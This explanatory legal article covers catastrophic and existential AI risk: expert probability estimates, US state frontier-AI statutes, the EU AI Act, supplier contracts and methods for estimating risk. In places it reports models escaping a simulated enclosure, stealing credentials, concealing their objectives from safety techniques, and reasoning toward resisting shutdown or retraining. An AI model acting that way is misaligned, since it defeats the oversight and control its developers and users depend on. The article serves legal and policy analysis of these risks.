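# Catastrophic and existential risk from AI in corporate legal practice and regulation

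## What existential and catastrophic AI risk mean for a lawyer or a regulator

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently and drastically damage humanity's future. Catastrophic risk covers very large harm short of extinction, such as an engineered epidemic that kills millions of people or a cyberattack that leaves a country without electricity for weeks. *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024), a study of lawyers who work on the subject, traces the worry to the computing pioneer Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good. In 2023 a large group of AI experts, including the three most-cited researchers in the field, signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a risk.

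Corporate lawyers now encounter catastrophic and existential AI risk in the documents they work on. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the prospectus for its initial public offering. In it, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes on catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models, and the European Union regulates what its AI Act calls systemic risk.

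### The two terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". This definition includes both extinction and outcomes in which people survive but can never recover, such as a world of irreversible and immense suffering.

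Bliss uses COVID-19 to show how far a catastrophe can be from extinction. It killed about one person in 500 worldwide, so a pandemic would have to be about 500 times deadlier to kill everyone. COVID-19 was a catastrophe by almost any measure, but courts, insurers and legislatures kept operating during it. Statutes that use the word "catastrophic" set their own thresholds, and a company's duties depend on those thresholds, not on the word's ordinary meaning.

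### Routes to harm

Legal writing on AI mostly discusses weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. In the first two, a person does the harm with help from an AI system. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, wrote that models of the GPT-4 generation could already give people without technical training some help in making chemical weapons, obtaining a pandemic virus or attacking computer networks. The evidence has since become firmer for cyberattacks than for biology. Anthropic's prospectus reports that attackers have used AI to find vulnerabilities, write malware and evade detection, while it describes misuse in biology as a danger that "could result in even greater harm".

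Loss of control can occur without a human wrongdoer. The argument for this risk starts from misalignment, the technical problem of a system pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Salib and Goldstein hold that nobody knows how to reliably train a capable system to have the intended goal, or how to audit a finished system to find out what goal it has. They argue that people who discover a misaligned system will want to switch it off or retrain it. Either step would stop the system from reaching its goal, so resistance serves that goal, whatever it is. People who foresee resistance have more reason to act early and forcefully, which gives the system more reason to resist first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

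Experiments give some support to part of this. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes an Anthropic test in which a model broke out of a simulated enclosure, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to finish its task. The test was controlled, and the article warns against taking it as proof that current systems pose an immediate extinction threat. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have also reported security incidents involving their AI systems, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk*. Anthropic's prospectus adds a reason for concern about the company's own oversight. The company's models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its safety research, and they have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

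The route to catastrophe affects who is responsible. If terrorists attack with an AI-designed pathogen, the developer can blame them, but if an autonomous system causes the damage, the closest people to hold responsible are the developer and whoever deployed the system.

### What a general counsel and a regulator decide

A company's general counsel, its chief lawyer, decides whether a frontier AI statute applies to that company and which promises it can safely publish in its safety framework, the document that sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The general counsel also advises on which warnings must reach the board, what the company tells investors, and whether it must report a particular event to the state. This work requires knowing what the company's own researchers think and have written down, but not having a personal view on whether AI will end civilisation.

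A regulator decides for a whole industry which developers to cover, what evidence to demand from them, how to check it and what penalties to impose. It can err by burdening a useful technology to prevent a disaster that was never going to happen, or by waiting for proof that arrives only with the disaster. Its decisions also reach further than any single company's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in Emily Chang's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026) that the danger comes from the technology combined with the existence of many countries and companies, with new companies ready to fill any gap. If he is right, a general counsel who makes one developer more careful removes only part of the risk.

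### Before the event, and after it

Legislators can address a risk with rules that apply before anything goes wrong, such as licences for nuclear plants and approval of new medicines. For AI, such rules could include compulsory tests before release, or the ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. These rules are hard to write because the people writing them must know in advance which precautions work.

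Duties to inform and oversee require less technical foresight. Under these duties, a developer must publish its safety framework, report dangerous incidents and warn its investors, and its directors must monitor serious risks. The duties give information to people who can act on it, but they don't set a required level of safety. The directors' duty to oversee comes from fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone who manages another's affairs to act with loyalty and care in the other's interest.

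Liability applies after harm occurs, when injured people sue. They usually claim negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken and that this failure caused the injury. Liability compensates victims, and the prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected loss, the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, is $100 million. A company that would have to pay for all the damage therefore saves money, on average, by taking the precaution.

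Extinction would be a greater harm than any other, but the company's expected payment for it is zero, whether the probability is one in a million or one in ten, because nobody would be left to collect. Relatives and estates ordinarily sue on behalf of the dead, but neither would exist, and nor would the company, its directors, its insurers or the court. Salib and Goldstein make this point about a hypothetical treaty-like contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other. After a breach, they write, "there would be no one left in the aftermath to sue."

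On Ord's definition, much of the loss from an existential catastrophe would fall on people who are never born because of it, and they would have no legal claim. One advocate Bliss interviewed remarked that future generations "don't get to chime in because: no time travel." Liability law also depends on repetition. Judges refine the standard of reasonable care as accidents come before them, but humanity has no past extinctions to learn from and, as Bliss observes, even one failure would be too many. If people survived an existential catastrophe, they would have little more chance of compensation if no independent court remained, or no defendant able to pay.

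Executives would die too, which gives them some reason to take care without any help from a court, but an executive who expects a rival to build the same system anyway may think that restraint gives up the market and saves nobody. Penalizing the AI system doesn't help either. On Salib and Goldstein's model, a misaligned system already faces shutdown, the worst humans can do to it, so a further threat adds no deterrence. They propose giving such systems rights to make contracts, hold property and bring some tort claims, so that peaceful trade is worth more to them than conflict. They concede that this might help a hostile system gain power, and that it fails once humans have nothing left to trade.

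Liability still deters smaller accidents. A company that has to pay when its agents break into someone else's network will improve its containment, which may also help against worse failures. How much it helps depends on whether small failures come first and resemble the worse ones. The law can reduce the risk of extinction itself only through what it requires beforehand.

### Stated probabilities

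People in the field call their estimate of the risk "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, but they define doom differently. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

Amodei's estimate has stayed at roughly 10 to 25%, but the outcome it refers to has varied, and none of the versions gives a time period. In July 2023 he put the chance that the technology goes wrong at perhaps 10 or 20% (Oreskovic, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, 2023). At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). In June 2026 Chang described the 10 to 25% range to him as the chance of "civilizational collapse"; he did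 not dispute this, and answered that 25% is too high and that the aim is to make it much lower. Nolan describes the same range as the probability that AI destroys humanity. A lawyer who needs the figure for a filing or a brief should quote one dated statement in its original words.

On 9 September 2026, after a colleague had resigned over safety, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", in a post reproduced in Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, but Hubinger called the risk from present models low and placed the danger in future systems that could improve themselves. Financial Express notes that Anthropic has not officially adopted his figure.

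Surveys give lower or similar numbers, depending on the question and the kind of average. The most recent large one is by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, who surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* gives the researchers' figure as 10% and notes that it can't be converted into a yearly risk because the question set no date. Salib and Goldstein cite 19% from an earlier survey, for loss of control that leads to extinction or something similar. That figure looks like a mean, which a minority of very high answers will pull upwards. The campaign group PauseAI gives the medians for 2023 as 5 to 10%. It also lists a study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which specialists put existential risk from AI at 3% and an AI catastrophe at 12%.

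Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, has given two quite different estimates of the risk from AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports his estimate as 10 to 20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection on the advocacy website If Anyone Builds It, includes a 2024 remark in which he put his personal estimate above 50%.

| Who | Date | Figure | Outcome | Period | Reported by |
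|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | by September 2026 | 99.99% | "doom" | none given | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | above 50% | existential threat | none given | If Anyone Builds It |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Elon Musk | by September 2025 | up to 20% | "doom" | none given | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | Outlook India |
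| Toby Ord | 2020 | 10% | existential catastrophe from AI | a century | Bliss |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | by September 2026 | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "doom" | none given | Axios |

These estimates are degrees of belief, not calculations from observed frequencies. Axios observes that "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI laboratory, but a passenger who heard it from an aircraft maker's head of safety would leave the plane. A judge or an investor is also likely to hear it as an alarm. Bliss adds that such estimates, including Ord's, could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction.

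### The case against taking the risk as given

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, regards any estimate of the risk as a wild guess. He argues that a superintelligent machine would have no intrinsic desire to preserve itself. The argument from misalignment does not depend on such a desire, since a system would do worse at almost any goal once switched off. But it assumes systems that pursue stable goals over long periods and against opposition, and sceptics can fairly ask for better evidence of those. Other researchers put the risk near zero because they think the field is not on the path to such systems. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports this view without naming them. Someone can also be concerned about the future without putting the risk high. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Bliss cites on this, put existential risk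 from all causes at probably below 1% over the next century.

Another objection concerns the companies' motives. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested to the BBC that some of the warnings may reflect public relations or marketing before the companies list their shares, according to The AZB. Critics had accused Anthropic of "doom marketing" well before its prospectus, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). State of AI accepts that talk of doom has helped Anthropic commercially, but doubts that any underwriter would want a senior safety researcher to announce, weeks before a share sale, that the company has no plan. Motive is weak evidence about the risk itself, but a better reason to ask for outside checks on what developers claim, whether the claims are alarming or reassuring.

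Another criticism is that focusing on extinction draws attention away from people whom AI harms today. Bliss records this criticism of the existential-risk movement, and also reports that lawmakers ask one advocate how they can think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". Advocates reply that protecting everyone's future continues the work of social justice. The objection is strongest where a legislature has time for only one AI bill, or an agency has money for only one team. It is weaker against measures that address both present harms and extinction risk, such as incident reports and protection for employees who speak up.

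These disputes are unlikely to end soon, so the burden of proof matters a good deal. This rule determines which side must establish a disputed fact, and that side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. When neither danger nor safety can be shown, a developer can release a model if the regulator must prove it dangerous before intervening, but not if the developer must prove it safe before release.

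## Which laws apply and what they count as catastrophic

The main laws on frontier AI are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act. They require developers of the most capable models to assess certain dangers, document how they handle them and report serious incidents, but they don't require developers to prove a model safe before release. Whether a company has these duties depends on how much computing power went into the model, how much the company earns, where people use the model, and whether the company built the model or buys access to it.

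### The scope tests in order

The three state laws cover a "frontier model", a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to perform that many. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two kinds of further training that adapt a model, so a developer can cross the threshold after the original training run has ended. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also counts anyone who has started training a model and intends to use that much computing as a frontier developer, so the law can apply to a company before its model is finished.

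The EU threshold is a tenth as high. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The state laws lack this flexibility, so they don't cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous it is. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

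Only the state laws add a revenue threshold. A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer, subject to most of the duties, if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, and revenue from any line of business counts. A frontier start-up with no sales is therefore a large frontier developer if a big retailer controls it. An independent laboratory whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes one in January 2027. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clauses name only large frontier developers.

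These laws can apply to companies headquartered elsewhere. The RAISE Act, as rewritten in 2026 by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". It therefore covers a London developer with no American office once a New York customer runs its model. The act exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. The EU AI Act likewise covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. SB 53's definitions contain no test of location, so a developer with few ties to California would have to rely on constitutional limits on a state's reach to avoid the law. City ordinances are a smaller concern because California and Illinois both bar local governments from regulating frontier developers' catastrophic risk.

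The last test is whether a company makes AI models or uses them. SB 53 regulates the companies that make the models, an approach New York and Illinois followed. MultiState (2025) contrasted SB 53 with laws aimed at "deployers", businesses that use AI tools to deal with their customers.

### A laboratory and a bank

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, earned $2 billion last year, and sells access to customers in New York, Chicago and Paris. It is a large frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois, and a provider of a model with systemic risk in the EU. California already requires it to publish a safety framework, New York will from 1 January 2027, and Illinois will from 1 January 2028. New York and Illinois also require it to file a disclosure statement identifying its owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the cost of administering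 the law.

One of its customers is a New York bank with revenue of $30 billion, which uses the model to answer customers' questions and summarise loan files. The bank's revenue is sixty times the state threshold, but the revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers, so the three state laws don't require the bank to have a safety framework or report incidents. It must still comply with banking, consumer and data protection law. In the EU, the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, including credit scoring, will bind it once they start to apply, but those rules mostly concern errors and discrimination in decisions about individuals.

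If the bank fine-tunes the model, it might seem to have trained a frontier model itself, because the statutes count both the original training run and later modifications. The California and New York statutes avoid this result by referring to the computing that "the person" has used or intends to use, and the bank's own share would be tiny. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) omits those words, so read literally it could turn a company that lightly adapts a frontier model into a frontier developer. Legislators probably didn't intend that, but a bank planning heavy training on an open model should ask the Illinois agency first. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used in the original training.

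The other difficulty is in the clauses on disclosure statements. New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file these statements, but allow a penalty of $1,000 a day against "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing. Neither act defines "large frontier model". On the widest reading, the penalty could apply to a bank that operates a model whose developer has failed to file. The better reading is that it applies only to those who had the duty to file, but the bank can easily remove the doubt by checking the list of filers that each state must publish.

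### California's definition, part by part

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above a certain size. It defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material", and sets no minimum probability. A developer whose own researchers have written about a danger will struggle to call it unforeseeable. Materiality is harder to predict. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone might be material because the harm is so large, or immaterial because it is so unlikely, and the text supports either argument. "Materially contribute" means that the model need not be the only cause, so the risk of a pathogen release can still qualify even if a terrorist would carry it out.

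The harm is large enough to count as catastrophic if more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or if property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries add together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries are enough. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data counts as well as destroyed buildings. The New York and Illinois acts expressly exclude falls in share value. Without that exclusion, stock market losses after an AI announcement could appear to meet the $1 billion threshold.

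All of this harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

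The cyberattack clause does not apply when an attack has human supervision, so it excludes one in which hackers closely direct a model as it shuts down a power grid. The evasion clause would cover that attack only if the model had also escaped someone's control. This is a large omission because misuse by people is one of the main routes to a cyber catastrophe. The weapons clause has no such limit and covers help to a human attacker from start to finish.

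The act excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the act's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer could rely on this exclusion if a model repeats a textbook, but less easily if it combines scattered papers into a working protocol that nobody had published. The act also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Finally, it excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". If the armed forces' lawful use of a frontier model led to nuclear war, SB 53 would not cover the risk, even though nuclear war is one of the more likely ways technology could kill most of humanity.

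### The four laws compared

New York and Illinois copied California's definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois version "virtually identical" to the other two, and a comparison of the three texts confirms this, including for the causes and exclusions. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act instead defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models.

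| Law | Harm covered | Dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident with a listed cause | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | In effect from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |
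| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as SB 53 | In effect from 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same as the RAISE Act |
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | Significant harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, able to spread at scale; no minimum number of deaths | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission's power to fine since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

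Press reports on Illinois need checking against the statute. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, gave the property threshold as $1 million and the effective date as 1 January 2028. The enacted text sets them at $1 billion and 1 January 2027. A company that relied on the article would expect the definition to cover routine accidents, and might miss a year of incident reporting. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates the signing to 7 July, but Dougherty, who reported from the ceremony, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) both give 6 July. In New York, S. 8828 repealed and replaced the whole article that the legislature had passed in 2025, so summaries from before the amendment can describe thresholds and fines that never took effect.

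Company size affects the European fine far more than the American ones. For a developer with $20 billion in worldwide turnover, the EU maximum is $600 million, while the maximum for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million. The states also penalize only particular failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a misleading statement, not reporting an incident, or not following the company's own framework. Illinois also penalizes not obtaining an audit. A developer that avoided all these failures and still caused a disaster would owe no penalty under the three acts. Injured people would have to sue under other law, since New York and Illinois expressly create no private right to sue for violations.

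### Extinction and 51 deaths

The state definitions cover human extinction without naming it. Extinction caused by a model that escaped its developer's control would meet them, because more than 50 people would die in an incident with a listed cause. The same definition, duties and maximum penalty apply to a risk of 51 deaths. The acts do not require a developer to treat extinction as worse, spend more on preventing it, or distinguish the two risks in its assessments. A developer may do so voluntarily, since each act allows frameworks to use "multiple-tiered thresholds" for dangerous capabilities.

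People who take extinction seriously may find this inadequate, and they are right that the stakes differ, but a threshold of 51 has two advantages even for them. It covers smaller failures that could give warning of larger ones. Legislators can also vote for it without believing that AI might end humanity, because they may still want a plan for a chemical attack that kills a hundred people. According to Dougherty, SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously, with only five votes against it in the Senate.

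The definitions fit existential catastrophes that people survive less well. Suppose companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until no human institution can take them back. If nobody dies and no property is damaged, this is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Lawyers might dispute whether even a violent takeover qualifies if it unfolded over several years, because none of the acts defines a "single incident".

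### Slow and cumulative harm

The single-incident rule also leaves out ordinary harms that grow large through repetition. If a model acting alone defrauded 200,000 people of $10,000 each, a developer could describe the $2 billion loss as 200,000 separate incidents. A prosecutor would answer that one faulty model running one scheme is one incident, and the text is unclear on this point. Fifty-one suicides over two years after conversations with a chatbot would not meet the definition because their causes are plainly separate. Neither would gradual damage to elections or widespread job losses.

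Some sudden violence also falls outside the definition. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, told Dougherty that the dangers were already real, citing an AI-inspired mass shooting and the use of AI systems against a municipal water utility. A shooting by a person involves none of the listed weapons and no autonomous conduct by a model, so it would not qualify even with more than 50 victims. The attack on the utility would qualify only if the AI had acted without meaningful human supervision or escaped control, and the damage had been large enough.

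Legislators had reasons to define catastrophe narrowly. A company can report an event with a date and a cause, but it cannot easily say when a slow decline in public trust became reportable. A broad definition would also apply rules meant for disasters to ordinary product complaints. The acts do cover some smaller harms, because their definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model that causes a single death or bodily injury.

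The EU definition covers much more slow harm, since it has no minimum number of victims and mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The state laws have no equivalent of the last. The breadth of the EU definition creates uncertainty, because a European developer has to judge what makes an effect on society "significant" and risks a fine of 3% of turnover if the Commission judges differently. California's thresholds are easier to apply because they are set in deaths and dollars.

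### Federal law and the White House Accord

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early October 2026. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), an alert of 1 September, noted that Congress had yet to enact a comprehensive AI framework. The main federal step in the following weeks was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court.

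The accord may still have legal consequences for a company that signed it. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a frontier developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that publicly claims to follow the accord while ignoring it could break that rule. General counsel should review statements about the accord as carefully as statements about the safety framework.

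All three states have prepared for a future federal law by allowing a state agency to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for state requirements. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard satisfies the corresponding state duty if it complies and violates state law if it doesn't. Morrison Foerster argues that these clauses may make courts less likely to find that a later federal law has implicitly displaced the state acts.

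The California and New York clauses cover only the reporting of critical safety incidents, and a developer using New York's must still send the state a copy of each federal report. Under the Illinois clause, complying with a federal standard can replace complying with the whole act, including its framework and audit requirements, but the conditions are harder to meet. The federal standard must have equivalent or stricter incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and require independent audits that match or exceed those in SB 315. A federal law on incident reporting alone could therefore satisfy New York's clause but not Illinois's. The White House Accord seems not to qualify in any of the three states, because each requires a standard for incident reporting and press accounts mention none in the Accord.

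### Contracts for companies that deploy a model

The bank in the earlier example has few duties or rights under these laws. Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, predicted that the law would affect most New York businesses through their checks on suppliers. In a contract, the developer can promise the customer that it will meet its duties to the state.

The bank's contract should address notice of incidents first. Developers report critical safety incidents to state agencies, not to customers, and all three states exempt those reports from public records laws, so the bank could keep using a compromised model for months after the state learned of the problem. The contract should require the developer to notify the bank of any critical safety incident that affects the model it uses, on the same timetable as the state report where the law and security allow. It should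 also let the bank suspend use immediately and require the developer to keep logs and help with any investigation.

The bank should also ask the developer to promise that it will follow its published safety framework and keep its disclosure statements current. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties for breach of a framework, but a customer can sue if the developer breaks a contractual promise. The developer should send the bank each new transparency report and warn it before replacing or materially changing the model, since a new version may have different capabilities and restrictions. The bank will have to stay within the permitted uses, and the contract should state how far it may fine-tune the model and who takes on any developer's duties that result from fine-tuning.

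The reporting channels in all three states are open to the public, so a bank whose staff see a model evade control can report it directly. Confidentiality terms need an exception so that a standard non-disclosure clause does not prevent such reports. The bank also needs a fallback, such as a second supplier or enough trained staff to do the work by hand, in case the developer withdraws the model at short notice.

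A large bank can negotiate most of this, but a small credit union will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms. The credit union can still read the published framework and transparency report before it signs, and check the state lists of filers. It can also limit what the model can do without a person's approval, which doesn't require the supplier's agreement.

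## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

A fire insurer can estimate next year's claims from past fires, but nobody can estimate the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic or a permanent loss of control over an AI system this way, because neither has happened. SB 53 and the EU AI Act still require developers to assess such risks, but largely let them choose the method. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best methods.

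### Breaking a scenario into steps

Assessors usually describe one way a disaster could happen and split it into steps that are easier to judge than the whole. Nuclear engineers did this on a large scale in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. They used fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from an initial failure through each safeguard that might stop it. Once they had a probability for each branch, they could calculate the probability of the whole accident. Jackson and colleagues warn that this method assumes engineers can list in advance how a system might fail. But a general-purpose AI model operates in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

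Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applied the approach to one scenario: an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. His model has six factors:

- the number of people with a given level of scientific training
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the police or other obstacles would not stop
- the share who would try in a given year
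- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

He took values from terrorism case studies, interviews, a forecasting survey and comparable events such as natural epidemics. To estimate the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, he put 40% on known virus designs being capable of causing one, 50% on the attacker identifying a capable design, and 80% on that virus then spreading. These multiply to 16%, which he rounded to about 20%, with a range of 10 to 40%.

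Righetti then asked what would change if AI enabled ten more in every hundred science graduates to make an influenza virus and helped attackers draw up plans that an expert panel rated satisfactory. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed his work and gave their own estimates.

| Estimate (90% range) | Baseline | With both AI capabilities, before new safeguards |
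|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15 to 13%) |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01 to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1 to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The ranges come from Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the model repeatedly (here 100,000 times), each time drawing a value for each factor from its range. Righetti's central figure for deaths in an epidemic is 2.5 million, and 0.15% of that is 3,750, not 2,000. The table's figures appear to be medians, the middle results of the simulations, and multiplying medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the product. A lawyer calculating expected loss needs the mean, which would be higher than the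 median because of rare, enormous epidemics.

The estimated increase in risk is more reliable than the estimated level. Some of the least certain inputs, such as the death toll, are the same in both columns and cancel out in the comparison. But the risk model covers only one scenario and leaves out attacks by states and attacks with anthrax. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can fully list the harmful events frontier AI might cause, and proposes that teams write structured accounts of imagined disasters before anyone attaches numbers to them. A company should therefore not describe the result for one scenario as the whole risk of its AI model.

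Cyberattacks are easier to model because criminals carry them out every day. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. The team calculated the expected losses from each by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine. In the other two, expected losses were lower than without AI, partly because the language models used in place of human experts gave ranges that were too narrow. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

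### Testing what a model can do

Most developers' safety frameworks avoid probabilities. They set a capability threshold, such as a score on a hacking test, and require particular safeguards once a model reaches it. An outsider can check whether a model has crossed the threshold without guessing how many terrorists there are. Murray and colleagues object that capability is only a source of risk, so a threshold can't show how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are enough. A threshold can substitute for a probability only if someone has worked out what is likely to happen once a model crosses it, as Righetti tried to do.

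Two studies show that AI's test scores can be a poor guide to how much it helps in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* found that most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. But forecasters overestimated how much AI would help with laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI to complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. If the groups were equal in size, about four people succeeded with AI and five with the internet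 alone, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested models from summer 2025, and later ones may help more.

Loss of control is harder still to test. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores models on several factors and multiplies the results. In simulated environments, the combined score had a correlation of 0.57 with loss-of-control risk. The score can help rank models, but a score of 0.2 does not mean a 20% chance of disaster. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) borrows methods from other safety-critical industries to look for hazardous situations when a laboratory uses a coding agent internally. For now, a company's records on loss of control will consist mostly of descriptions and scores rather than probabilities.

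### Using near misses

Smaller events can expose a bad estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage while actual yearly losses stay flat, which should prompt a review. Near misses also show how often the early steps of a scenario occur. If a laboratory records five escapes from test environments in a year, the yearly risk from escapes is roughly five times the chance that one escape becomes a catastrophe, though that chance remains a guess.

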